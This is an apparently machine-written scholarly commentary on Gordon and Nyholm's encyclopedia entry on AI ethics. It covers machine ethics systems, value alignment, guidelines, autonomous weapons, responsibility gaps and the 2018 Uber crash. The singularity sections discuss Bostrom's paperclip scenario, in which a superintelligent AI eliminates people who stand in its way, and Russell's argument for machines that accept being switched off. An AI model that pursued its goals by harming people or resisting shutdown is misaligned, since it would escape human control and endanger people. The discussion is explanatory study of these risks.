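# Gordon and Nyholm's "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy

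## What the entry is, how it divides the field and how it is used

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is a survey article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy by the philosophers John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm. It covers a young branch of applied ethics that asks how people should build and use artificial intelligence and what, if anything, they could come to owe a machine. Gordon and Nyholm wrote it in about 2021, a year or so before ChatGPT appeared. Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is another free overview of the field.

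### The encyclopedia and the two authors

Volunteers have run the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (IEP) since 1995, without funding, and anyone can read it for free. According to its *About the IEP* page, an author sends an article to the editor for that subject area, who may reject it immediately. Promising articles go to referees, usually two. The general editors then almost always approve the area editor's recommendation. The referees are academic specialists and the review is blind, according to the IEP's *Submissions* page.

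The intended reader is an advanced undergraduate in philosophy, or a scholar who works on something else. The editors of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compare their articles with those in Scientific American, which scientists write but mostly not for other scientists. They want an article to survey its field rather than advance it as a journal paper should, and in their *Guidelines for Authors* they tell contributors that an encyclopedia article is "not the place to defend an original thesis". Gordon and Nyholm sometimes depart from this by giving their own verdicts on machine ethics (the attempt to build machines that follow ethical principles in their decisions) and on the moral status of robots.

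The entry is undated because the IEP doesn't post publication dates, but "about 2021" is a fairly safe inference. The newest works in its bibliography are from 2021: a chapter on AI ethics assistants by O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, and Okyere-Manu's collection on African values and technology. Several papers from 2020 are still listed as "online first", meaning they had not yet been assigned to a journal issue. Müller also dates the entry to 2021 in the bibliography of the Stanford entry. The text may have been corrected slightly since then, because the IEP's editors let authors make minor corrections at any time. The editors keep old versions for their own records and refer the public to archive.org.

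Gordon was at Vytautas Magnus University in Lithuania at the time, and Nyholm at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. The entry draws directly on three papers Gordon published in 2020, about the pitfalls of building moral machines, what people owe to intelligent robots, and whether an artificial agent could be a moral or legal person. Nyholm had worked on self-driving cars. In 2016, Nyholm and Smids examined how far programming a car for unavoidable crashes resembles the trolley problem, the thought experiment about killing one person to save five. In 2018, Nyholm published a two-part guide to the ethics of such crashes and a paper on who bears responsibility when people and automated systems act together. By 2020, Nyholm's interests had widened to human-robot relations in general, the subject of the book *Humans and Robots*, and included work with Lily Frank on sex robots that appear to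 love their owners.

Eleven of the roughly 150 references in the entry are to the authors' own work, three by Gordon and eight by Nyholm, alone or with others. That is not excessive, since John Danaher, another philosopher of technology, also appears eight times. The placement of the self-citations matters more than their number. Gordon and Nyholm cite one of Gordon's papers for the division of machine ethics into three types of approach, and they base their objection to the view that robots get moral status from their relationships with people on another. A student who wants a second opinion on either point will have to look elsewhere. The IEP normally limits bibliographies to 50 works unless the general editors approve more, so this one, at three times that length, is a better reading list than most articles there can offer.

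### What counts as AI

Gordon and Nyholm define AI as "the use of machines to do things that would normally require human intelligence". They use the term broadly, to include machine learning without being limited to it. Machine learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, people provide much of the guidance, typically by labelling examples with the right answers. In self-supervised learning, the system creates its own training tasks from raw data, for instance by hiding a word in a sentence and predicting it. The entry mentions self-supervised learning only as an aim of researchers such as Yann LeCun. It does not discuss large language models, which are trained this way and power today's chatbots.

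The wide definition lets Gordon and Nyholm treat a science-fiction robot, a credit-scoring program and a future superintelligence in one article. Its weak point is that it defines intelligence by reference to humans. In the Stanford entry as it stood in spring 2021, Müller counted any computational system whose complex behaviour helps it reach goals, and refused to restrict intelligence to what would require intelligence if a person did it.

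The entry's breadth creates another problem. In *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, a 2024 handbook chapter, Frank and Klincewicz argue that a problem doesn't belong to AI ethics just because AI is involved. Their example is a program that predicts which offenders will commit another crime. If people object to the practice of predicting crime, then a magic eight ball (a toy that gives random answers) would deserve the same scrutiny when used for that purpose. Several of Gordon and Nyholm's machine bias cases, including parole and policing, raise the same doubt about whether the algorithm or the institution is the proper target, but Gordon and Nyholm don't discuss it.

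Gordon and Nyholm explain the usual split between narrow and general AI. Narrow (or weak) AI handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or Go. General AI, or AGI, would handle many different tasks that call for humanlike intelligence. They write that current systems "can only solve one particular task". That was already becoming doubtful around 2020, with the first popular language models, and it is false in 2026, when a single model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form. The IEP's editors ask authors to avoid words like "now" and "currently" because such statements become outdated, as this one did within a couple of years.

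This passage also contains a confusion that updating it would not fix. Gordon and Nyholm equate general AI with strong AI, the philosopher John Searle's term, and report that his Chinese room argument of 1980 was meant to show that general AI is impossible in principle. Searle imagines a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. His argument is against the idea that running the right program amounts to understanding, and it sets no limit on the tasks a machine can perform. If he is right, a machine might do everything a person can do and still understand nothing, so the broad abilities of present systems don't refute the argument.

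### Eight debates and a section on guidelines

The main part of the entry goes through eight debates, in this order:

- Machine ethics. Gordon and Nyholm begin with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and then assess three systems that researchers have proposed for making moral decisions.
- Autonomous systems, meaning self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Here they recount two fatal crashes, a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, and ask who should answer for harm that no person directly decided on.
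- Machine bias, with eight examples that run from hiring to face recognition.
- Opacity: decisions whose reasons the people affected can't find out. Sometimes a company keeps its algorithm secret, sometimes people lack the training to follow it, and sometimes even the experts are in the dark.
- Machine consciousness, including the proposal that nobody should build a machine that can suffer.
- The moral status of intelligent machines. This is the longest of the eight, and Gordon argues elsewhere for robot rights of just the kind it ends by endorsing.
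- The singularity (the point at which machines match or overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves) and value alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals fit human values.
- A bundle of "other debates": AI as a moral adviser, the future of work, friendship and love with machines, the loss of human skills through dependence, and the habit of attributing human qualities to machines.

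A shorter section on ethical guidelines for AI follows. It is based on a 2019 review of 84 guideline documents and includes some sharp criticism of industry influence.

Four of the eight debates (machine ethics, consciousness, moral status, the singularity) are mainly about what machines are or might become. The entry has less on what companies and governments do with AI than a newcomer might expect, and one paragraph on the future of work.

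The oddest gap is privacy. Gordon and Nyholm name it in their opening summary as one of the things AI may harm, and again, with surveillance, among the issues "of utmost significance", but they give it no section of its own. It comes up again only in passing, chiefly in the material on guidelines, where 47 of the 84 documents feature it. They may have omitted it because they assign data security and privacy to computer ethics, which they treat as a neighbouring subject within the ethics of technology. That division is defensible in theory, but it leaves out the topic Müller put first in the Stanford entry.

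### Three periods, and how they have fared

The opening summary of the entry also divides the field by date:

| Period | Issues |
|---|---|
| Short term (early 21st century) | Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, biased algorithms in the legal system, surveillance and the loss of privacy, decisions by AI that nobody can explain |
| Mid term (2040s to the end of the century) | AI governance, the moral and legal status of intelligent machines, human-machine interaction, mass automation |
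| Long term (from the 2100s) | The singularity, mass unemployment, space colonisation |

Gordon and Nyholm call this scheme common but cite no source, which fits the IEP's preference for summaries without citations. Nothing later in the entry depends on the scheme, but it matters because the IEP's editors believe the vast majority of readers read only the opening summary. The editors may also rewrite summaries themselves, so the wording may not be entirely Gordon and Nyholm's.

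The short-term list has held up well, as every item on it is a current topic in Müller's 2026 revision of the Stanford entry. Autonomous weapons, which critics in the 1980s dismissed as fantasy, now exist by Müller's account, at least for easily identifiable targets such as vehicles and ships.

Some items on the mid-term list, which begins in the 2040s, were already current when the entry appeared in 2021. AI governance was one, as the entry itself has a section on guidelines that governments and companies had already issued. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates uses of AI according to their risk, followed on 13 June 2024. Human-machine interaction was also under way, and Gordon and Nyholm themselves discuss people's attachment to social robots. Automation is harder to judge. Müller writes in the 2026 revision that AI's effect on the labour market is "now clearly visible", unlike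 in 2020, but also that AI appeared for the moment to be creating more employment overall. Nobody has confirmed that machines have moral or legal status, and the standard view remains that they have no moral status of any kind, so the entry's date for that item may prove right or too early.

Then there is the singularity, which the summary puts in the 2100s. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose book Gordon and Nyholm cite on this very subject, expected it by 2045. Expectations have since moved further in that direction. Müller reports that computing power has grown faster since about 2010 than Kurzweil predicted and that most forecasts of AI's impact over the last five years turned out too low. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that "we know how to build AGI". None of this proves that a singularity is near, or that one will come at all, and some philosophers argue that it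 won't. But a date after 2100 is now an unusual position among people who expect it, and a beginner who reads only the summary will take it for the consensus. (The summary also has mass automation arriving some sixty years before mass unemployment. Gordon and Nyholm don't explain what would fill the gap.)

Better dates wouldn't fully repair the scheme. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to sorting AI issues by time in the first place. They looked at how researchers used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" and found four different scales tangled together:

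- capabilities, or whether an issue concerns present systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts, or whether the effects come soon or far in the future;
- certainty, or how well people understand the issue;
- extremity, or how large the harm could be.

An issue can rank high on one scale and low on another. Biased algorithms already exist, but the inequality they entrench could last for generations, which someone who files bias under "short term" is likely to overlook. The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe an exchange in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. The real disagreement was over whether work on the problem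 today is important and feasible.

The objection applies more strongly to the entry than to most of the writing Prunkl and Whittlestone had in mind, because calendar dates turn a loose grouping into a forecast. Gordon and Nyholm seem to have placed the singularity in the 2100s because it is speculative and extreme, but neither quality is a reason to assign a date. However, Prunkl and Whittlestone were criticizing the two-way split and wanted a middle period, although by that they meant the next five to ten years.

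### Next to the Stanford entry

Müller's article came first. The *Online Philosophy Resources Weekly Update*, a digest on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, listed it as new on 4 May 2020, and Glawson listed the revised version there in late March 2026. In the original, Müller complained that the field had no authoritative overview, so the article "must propose an ordering where little order exists". Gordon and Nyholm refer readers to this ordering as "a similar list".

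However, Gordon and Nyholm's order is nearly the reverse of Müller's. Müller's original entry starts with AI systems as tools that people make and use, covering privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment and autonomous systems. It then turns to machines as moral subjects and ends with superintelligence. Gordon and Nyholm open with machine ethics, so they discuss how to program a moral robot before they discuss biased hiring programs. That starting point was more natural in 2010 than in 2021. In the 2026 revision, Müller is glad that scholars no longer equate AI ethics with machine ethics. Gordon and Nyholm don't equate them either, but their order reflects an earlier time when people did.

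The gap in coverage has widened. The revised Stanford entry begins with privacy and data protection, then turns to manipulation, including faked video and web pages designed to trick users. It adds discussions of AI's energy use and its effects on democracy and the distribution of wealth. Language models come up throughout, as sources of ethical advice and of confident falsehoods, and as candidates for moral agency, though some authors conclude that they lack its essential features. A short section on policy covers the EU's AI Act and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Gordon and Nyholm have a section on guidelines but none on the other topics.

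Gordon and Nyholm cover moral status better than Müller, who gives the question a few dense paragraphs, most of which refer readers to other people's work. Gordon and Nyholm lay out three positions with their premises and explain what is wrong with two of them, which is more useful to someone new to the arguments. Their prose is also easier to read.

The Stanford article is kept more up to date. Müller rewrote it because he thinks more has probably appeared on the subject since early 2020 than in all the years before. Nothing in the IEP entry's bibliography is later than 2021. The IEP doesn't require authors to update their articles on a fixed timetable, although its editors may request changes and can replace an article if its author is unable to revise it.

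### Classroom use and citation

There is little evidence that teachers assign the entry. The relevant reading lists instead include other work by Nyholm or other IEP articles. In Sweden, Linköping University's 2024 list for a course also called *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* omits the entry but includes a chapter from Nyholm's 2023 book *This is Technology Ethics* and two Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, one on justice and one on computing and moral responsibility. A Stockholm University list from spring 2024 includes an IEP article, Thomas Polger's "Functionalism", and the first part of Nyholm's guide to self-driving car crashes.

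The clearest documented citation is in the 2026 revision of Müller's Stanford entry. In a short history of the field, Müller lists Gordon and Nyholm's entry among the first surveys and books on AI ethics, next to Mark Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics* and an Oxford handbook. He cites it only for its place in that history and takes no argument from it. The IEP's figure of 8.2 million visitors a year doesn't show how many people read the entry, since it covers the whole encyclopedia of more than 900 articles.

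Students who cite the entry should check its references before copying them. Gordon and Nyholm cite works by Bostrom from 2016 and 2018, but their bibliography lists only his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A paper by Nicholas Agar is dated 2019 in the text and 2020 in the bibliography, and Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* appears under both 2009 and 2010. The bibliography also omits other works cited in the text, including Nagel (1974) on consciousness, Hauskeller (2017) on relationships with robots and Jing and Doorn (2020) on Confucian ethics. The IEP's suggested citation for the entry ends with the date on which the reader consulted it, while Müller dates the entry 2021.

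## Machine ethics, value alignment and the question of whose values

Gordon and Nyholm open their first debate with the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which extends the first law's protection to humanity as a whole. He numbered it zero because it overrides the other three in his fiction, so a robot may harm a person if humanity's safety requires it. Gordon and Nyholm obscure this priority by listing the law fourth.

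Gordon and Nyholm share what they call the standard view, that Asimov's laws are important but insufficient. They point out that Asimov never claimed otherwise and got some of his plots from the trouble the laws cause. That is fair to Asimov but doesn't explain what the laws lack. One big gap is that a robot can't apply them without knowing what counts as harm, and engineers who try them out tend to pick easy cases. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, survey 48 designs for ethical machines. In several of them, a robot with Asimov-like rules has to keep a person, played by another robot, from falling into a hole. Falling into a hole is clearly harm, but the laws would help much less if the robot had to decide whether to tell someone a painful truth.

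### Three systems

Gordon and Nyholm then give an example of each of three approaches. Bottom-up systems learn from examples, top-down systems start from an ethical theory, and mixed systems combine the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues trace this division to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen and others.

The bottom-up example is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections change during training. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, used it to test the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that one could learn right from wrong from cases, without general principles. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a later version in detail. Its input is a short description in which Jack or Jill kills the other or lets the other die, usually with a motive or a consequence. Its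 output is 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" gets −1, while a killing in self-defence that results in many innocent people surviving gets 1. After training on cases labelled with the answers, the network classifies new ones.

The network fails when a case needs to be reconsidered. Guarini's example comes from the philosopher Judith Thomson, who imagined waking up to find that strangers had connected your body to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Some people think disconnecting is permissible but oppose abortion after rape, then change their minds when they notice how similar the situations are. Guarini successfully trained the network to give those people's original answers. But when he measured how it represented one of the pregnancy cases internally, the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the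 impermissible ones. A person who sensed that similarity might reconsider, but the network can't, because it only sorts cases and can't produce reasons, even for its own use.

The top-down example is MoralDM, which Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) describe in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*. It takes dilemmas in simplified English, which software translates into formal logic with some human help. If no "sacred value" (one that people refuse to trade against others) is at stake, MoralDM picks the option with the best total consequences. If one is at stake, it gives less weight to total consequences and favors inaction.

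One of the dilemmas concerns a convoy taking food to a refugee camp. Redirecting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. MoralDM scores redirecting at 900 and doing nothing at −900. It then asks whether the scores are close, where A and B count as close if

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

and k is a number from 0 to 1. The higher k is, the less the difference in lives matters. Because causing a death violates a sacred value, MoralDM raises k from 0 to 1, treats the options as close and leaves the convoy alone, as the participants in the original psychology study tended to do. (The formula as printed doesn't give this result. The scores are 1,800 apart, and with k at 1 the limit is 900.) Had MoralDM found a big enough gap between the scores, it would have chosen the better total despite the sacred value, a detail that Gordon and Nyholm leave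 out.

The label "top-down" only partly fits MoralDM, which also reasons by analogy with dilemmas it has already solved. Dehghani and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches what the human subjects chose. By that standard, MoralDM got 8 out of 8 scenarios right in one test and 11 out of 12 in another, although the researchers had to encode 8 of the 12 by hand. Its rules failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements because they didn't mark land as sacred to Israelis.

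The mixed example is LIDA, a computer model of human thinking in general. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, explain how it could handle moral choices. Many small programs compete for the system's attention, and the system sends the winner's message to all the others about five to ten times a second. Suppose an employee is tempted to copy the company's expensive Photoshop software onto a home computer. One program proposes copying it, which starts a timer. Another objects that this would be stealing, which stops the timer. A third supports the proposal because most of the use would be for work, and the timer restarts with slightly less time. If the timer runs out with no further objection, the system normally acts on the proposal. Repeated use can turn a rule into a habit, so that the proposal doesn't come up.

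Gordon and Nyholm call LIDA "an AGI software", which makes it sound more finished than it was. Wallach and colleagues write that nobody has completed an AGI system, and that LIDA as yet has no way to represent other people's beliefs and intentions. A deeper problem with the design is that an objection loses strength each time it comes up, so a strong enough wish will eventually outlast a weakly activated objection, however good the reason behind it.

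### Describing morality and prescribing it

Gordon and Nyholm's main objection is that MoralDM and LIDA belong to descriptive ethics, because they model how people decide, while a moral machine needs a model of how they should decide. Gordon and Nyholm call it "misleading and seriously flawed" to treat the majority's answer as the correct one. In the convoy case, for example, leaving the convoy alone results in 900 more deaths than redirecting it. Utilitarians and their opponents disagree about whether leaving it alone is right, and a psychology experiment can't settle that disagreement.

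Gordon and Nyholm's objection is sound, but the researchers had already conceded much of it. Dehghani and colleagues set out to model psychological findings and mostly say so, though in one line they suggest that a closer analogy is more likely to give "the correct moral" decision. Wallach and colleagues call LIDA "morally neutral" and accept that a machine built on it might not live up to ethical ideals. Gordon and Nyholm don't raise the objection against Guarini's network, which they describe as learning from "known correct answers". It applies there too, because Guarini chose the answers on abortion to mimic what some people believe.

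They also don't say where a machine should get its norms instead. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend starting from ethical theories adapted to the field in question, partly because relying on popular morality means deciding whose opinions count and how to measure and combine them. But philosophers disagree about theories too. *Computational ethics* (2022) proposes a compromise based on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and considered judgments to each other until they fit. On that approach, findings about how people decide count as evidence, but a principle can override them. This seems a better use for something like MoralDM than copying the majority or ignoring it.

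In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model that answers moral questions about everyday situations. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments that crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) had labelled for earlier datasets. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics and denied that it was a normative system. Critics replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that this "conflates descriptive and normative ethics", because calling an action wrong already means saying that people ought not to do it. Even a perfectly representative sample of opinion would show only what people think.

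That reply strengthens Gordon and Nyholm's point. They say that a descriptive model can't do a normative job, and Delphi's critics add that a machine that gives verdicts is doing that job, whatever its makers call it. Going from 20 scenarios to 1.7 million judgments doesn't affect either claim.

Companies now also write charters that set out how their language models should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. The first published version, from 2023, drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI's own rules outrank the instructions of developers who build on the model, and developers' instructions outrank those of users. The model follows defaults where none of these rules or instructions apply.

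A charter like the Model Spec escapes the objection in form, because it prescribes behavior rather than describing what people do. But the company still has to justify what it prescribes, so the objection becomes a question of why it chose these values and who gave it the authority to choose them. A charter is still some progress, since outsiders can read it and argue with it, which is much harder to do with 1.7 million labels.

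A charter also escapes the objection only in part, because it can't foresee every case and the model needs judgment for the rest. A charter can tell a model to minimize harm, but what the model treats as harm in an unforeseen case depends heavily on what it learned from human writing and ratings. The more a company relies on judgment instead of detailed rules, the more the model's behavior depends on this descriptive material. In Gordon and Nyholm's terms these are mixed systems, and their objection still applies to the bottom-up part.

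### The singularity

The values of a machine matter most if it can outwit the people who made it. Gordon and Nyholm introduce that prospect with a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

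Gordon and Nyholm end the quotation there, leaving out Good's proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Müller includes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The omission is unfortunate because the proviso sums up the problem of value alignment.

The weakest step in the argument is from better machines to an explosion. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might have to wait for new factories and slow experiments, in which case machines would pull ahead gradually. On the other hand, Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start the process.

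Ray Kurzweil thought better hardware would get us to such a machine. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing capacity by 2010. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought faster chips wouldn't be enough without conceptual breakthroughs in language, common sense and learning. Kurzweil's view has held up better than many philosophers expected. Müller agrees that intelligence isn't the same as processing power, but he attributes most progress in AI to faster processors, larger storage and more investment. He also credits new algorithms, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. So Russell was right that new ideas were needed, though the big gains came from running them on far more hardware.

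Gordon and Nyholm contrast the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who dismisses the singularity as a myth, with Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who think advanced AI could end human history. Ord would treat it like nuclear weapons. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Floridi sets a high bar for intelligence, and in later work, by Müller's account, he counts language models as agents without intelligence. Bostrom's worry requires only a system that is extremely good at achieving its aims, whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent. So even if Floridi is right, Bostrom's worry could still hold. Müller notes that this worry has since become mainstream, including at the major AI companies, and adds that even philosophers who reject it should allow that they might be wrong.

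Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and which gets rid of people because they are in the way. Gordon and Nyholm tell the story without the two premises that support it, so a student who reads only their version will miss where the real disagreement is. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. Kantians have long disputed the orthogonality thesis, arguing that a more rational being would also understand morality better. Müller and Cannon argue that the two premises rely on different notions of intelligence, only one of which includes moral thinking.

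### The right goals, or doubt about them

As Gordon and Nyholm present it, Bostrom's remedy is to give the machine the right goals before it becomes powerful. The example of a harmless-sounding goal that turns out to be lethal shows why this is difficult. Russell instead proposes three rules for designers: the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should ultimately learn about them from human behaviour.

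Gordon and Nyholm suggest that these rules might update or replace Asimov's, but they don't explain why uncertainty would make a machine safer. Suppose a machine's plan is equally likely to benefit its owner by 10 or harm them by 6. If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is 5 − 3 = 2. If it asks first, and the owner stops the plan whenever it would do harm, the expected value is 5 + 0 = 5. An uncertain machine therefore has a reason to ask and to let people switch it off. A machine that is certain of its goal gains nothing by asking, which is the danger in Bostrom's approach if the designers make a mistake.

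The arithmetic assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, and people often can't. The third rule has a related weakness, and it's strange that Gordon and Nyholm don't mention it, because they raise the same objection to MoralDM. People smoke, procrastinate and vote in anger, so a machine that studied their behaviour would still have to decide which choices reflect what they really want. The first rule doesn't help with that, or with cases where one person's preferences include hurting another. Russell relies on behaviour, while a chain of command like OpenAI's relies on instructions, which are easier to interpret but can be just as foolish.

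### Whose values

Gordon and Nyholm raise the question of whose preferences a machine should follow. They take their answer from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who starts from the premise that reasonable people disagree about values and will go on disagreeing. Borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral outlooks could all accept, each for their own reasons, instead of deciding which outlook is true. A Catholic and an atheist might agree, for different reasons, that an AI system shouldn't deceive its users.

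To judge how likely such agreement is, Gordon and Nyholm turn to the 2019 review of 84 AI guidelines by Jobin and colleagues. Transparency featured in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6. Gordon and Nyholm see "a significant degree of overlap" in the top five. Hermann (2021), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, notes that the review also found no principle that appeared in all 84.

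Even the overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because Jobin and colleagues grouped many terms together to get these totals. "Justice and fairness" includes consistency, equality, equity, plurality and redress. Someone who wants an algorithm to treat all applicants alike and someone who wants it to make up for past discrimination both count as supporters of justice, but they would build different systems. Transparency, the most popular principle, may not be a moral value in its own right. Hermann notes that some scholars regard it as a condition that makes other ethical practices possible.

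People can also share a list of values and rank them differently. Hermann's examples come from marketing, where personal recommendations compete with privacy, but any guideline that endorses competing values without ranking them leaves the difficult choice between them unresolved. Gordon and Nyholm mention research that found large differences between cultures over what self-driving cars should do in a crash. A count of documents also measures only what institutions were willing to publish, whereas Gabriel is looking for principles that people could accept on reflection.

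Institutions may have their own reasons for publishing AI ethics guidelines. Gordon and Nyholm report the charge of "ethics washing", which means giving an ethical stamp of approval to something that may not deserve it. Their main case is the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. The expert group behind them had few ethicists and many industry representatives, who had an interest in playing down ethical worries, and critics found the result vague and "toothless". One critic, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was a member of the group. He also called the idea of trustworthy AI "nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. That objection is mostly about the choice of word, but later events support the complaint about industry influence. Müller dates the era of "AI Principles" to about 2015–20 and writes that most of the ethics or safety committees at large AI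 firms were dismantled in the 2020s.

Gordon and Nyholm also accuse many of the panels of Western bias for ignoring African and Asian perspectives. They see modest progress in academic journals, where some articles apply Confucian ethics or the southern African philosophy of ubuntu, which understands a person through relationships with others. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023), a larger review, identified 17 recurring principles in 200 guidelines and policies, but most of the documents came from Western Europe and North America, which suggests that the imbalance lasted. Wider participation might well reduce the agreement that Jobin and colleagues found, but Gabriel's proposal needs it, because principles can't be presented as acceptable to everyone if only some of the affected people had a say in them.

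## Autonomous systems, responsibility gaps, bias and opacity

Disagreement about values matters most when a machine's decision can kill someone, as with the autonomous weapons and self-driving cars that Gordon and Nyholm discuss. Most people regard deaths from self-driving cars as a regrettable but foreseeable side effect of a useful technology. Autonomous weapons are designed to kill, and some philosophers think it is always wrong to leave intentional killing to a machine.

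### Weapons and cars

The roboticist Ronald Arkin hopes autonomous weapons would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. He proposed fitting them with an "ethical governor", software that would make them always follow the rules of war. Some critics doubt that software could interpret those rules, which can require weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage. Others worry that governments with such weapons would go to war more often, or that an enemy could hack them.

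A better governor would answer only the doubt about interpretation. If it halved the war crimes in each war but governments fought twice as many wars, the total number of war crimes would stay the same and the number of lawful killings would rise. Hacking is a particular problem for Arkin because an attacker who controls the weapon's software may be able to switch off the governor.

The campaign to "stop killer robots" calls for a ban on them, partly to preserve "meaningful human control". Gordon and Nyholm don't say what makes control meaningful. This matters because an officer with two seconds to approve each target has only nominal control.

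With cars, the debate is about "ethics settings", the rules for what a car does when it can't avoid a crash. Suppose five people appear on the road, and the car can't stop in time and can avoid them only by swerving into one person on the curb. This looks like the trolley problem. Gordon and Nyholm cite six works on how far the comparison holds but don't report their findings. One of the six, by Nyholm and Smids, identifies three differences. Many people decide in advance how to program a car, while one bystander decides on the spot what to do about the trolley. Trolley cases set aside legal and moral responsibility. They also stipulate exactly what each choice will cause, but a car's programmers have to work with probabilities.

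### The responsibility gap

If an autonomous machine kills someone, it may be unclear who should be held responsible for the death. Gordon and Nyholm call this a responsibility gap. They cite Andreas Matthias, Robert Sparrow and John Danaher, who make different arguments about it, but they don't go through those arguments.

Matthias (2004) notes that a machine's designers, owners or operators usually bear responsibility for its faults because they control how it works. But a learning machine changes how it works as it gains experience, so Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over its actions to be responsible for them. Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that society must then choose between doing without such machines and accepting some harms for which nobody is responsible.

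*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) summarizes Sparrow's (2007) argument that no one can be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmers aren't responsible, because they can't fully predict or control what the weapon will do. The commanding officers aren't either, because their orders don't fully determine its actions. And it makes no sense to hold the weapon itself responsible, because it can't suffer from punishment. Sparrow takes this as a reason not to use such weapons at all, since a just war requires that someone be responsible for the killing.

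Danaher argued in 2016 that when people are harmed, they usually want someone to be punished. If a robot did the harm and no human is fully to blame, that wish has no proper target, which Danaher calls a "retribution gap". Compulsory insurance could compensate the victims without satisfying their wish for punishment.

Gordon and Nyholm add that good outcomes can also create a responsibility gap, because it may be just as unclear who deserves praise for them. They expect people to be more willing to claim responsibility for a machine's successes than for its failures.

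### A death in Arizona

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Gordon and Nyholm write that the system classified her first as "unknown", then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and decided to brake when it was too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a messier sequence:

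| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
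| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Every time its label for her changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept losing the information that she was walking into the car's path.

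With 1.2 seconds left, only very hard braking could have helped. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Gordon and Nyholm's statement that the system "decided to apply the brakes" is misleading, since Uber's design ruled out hard braking in this situation. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

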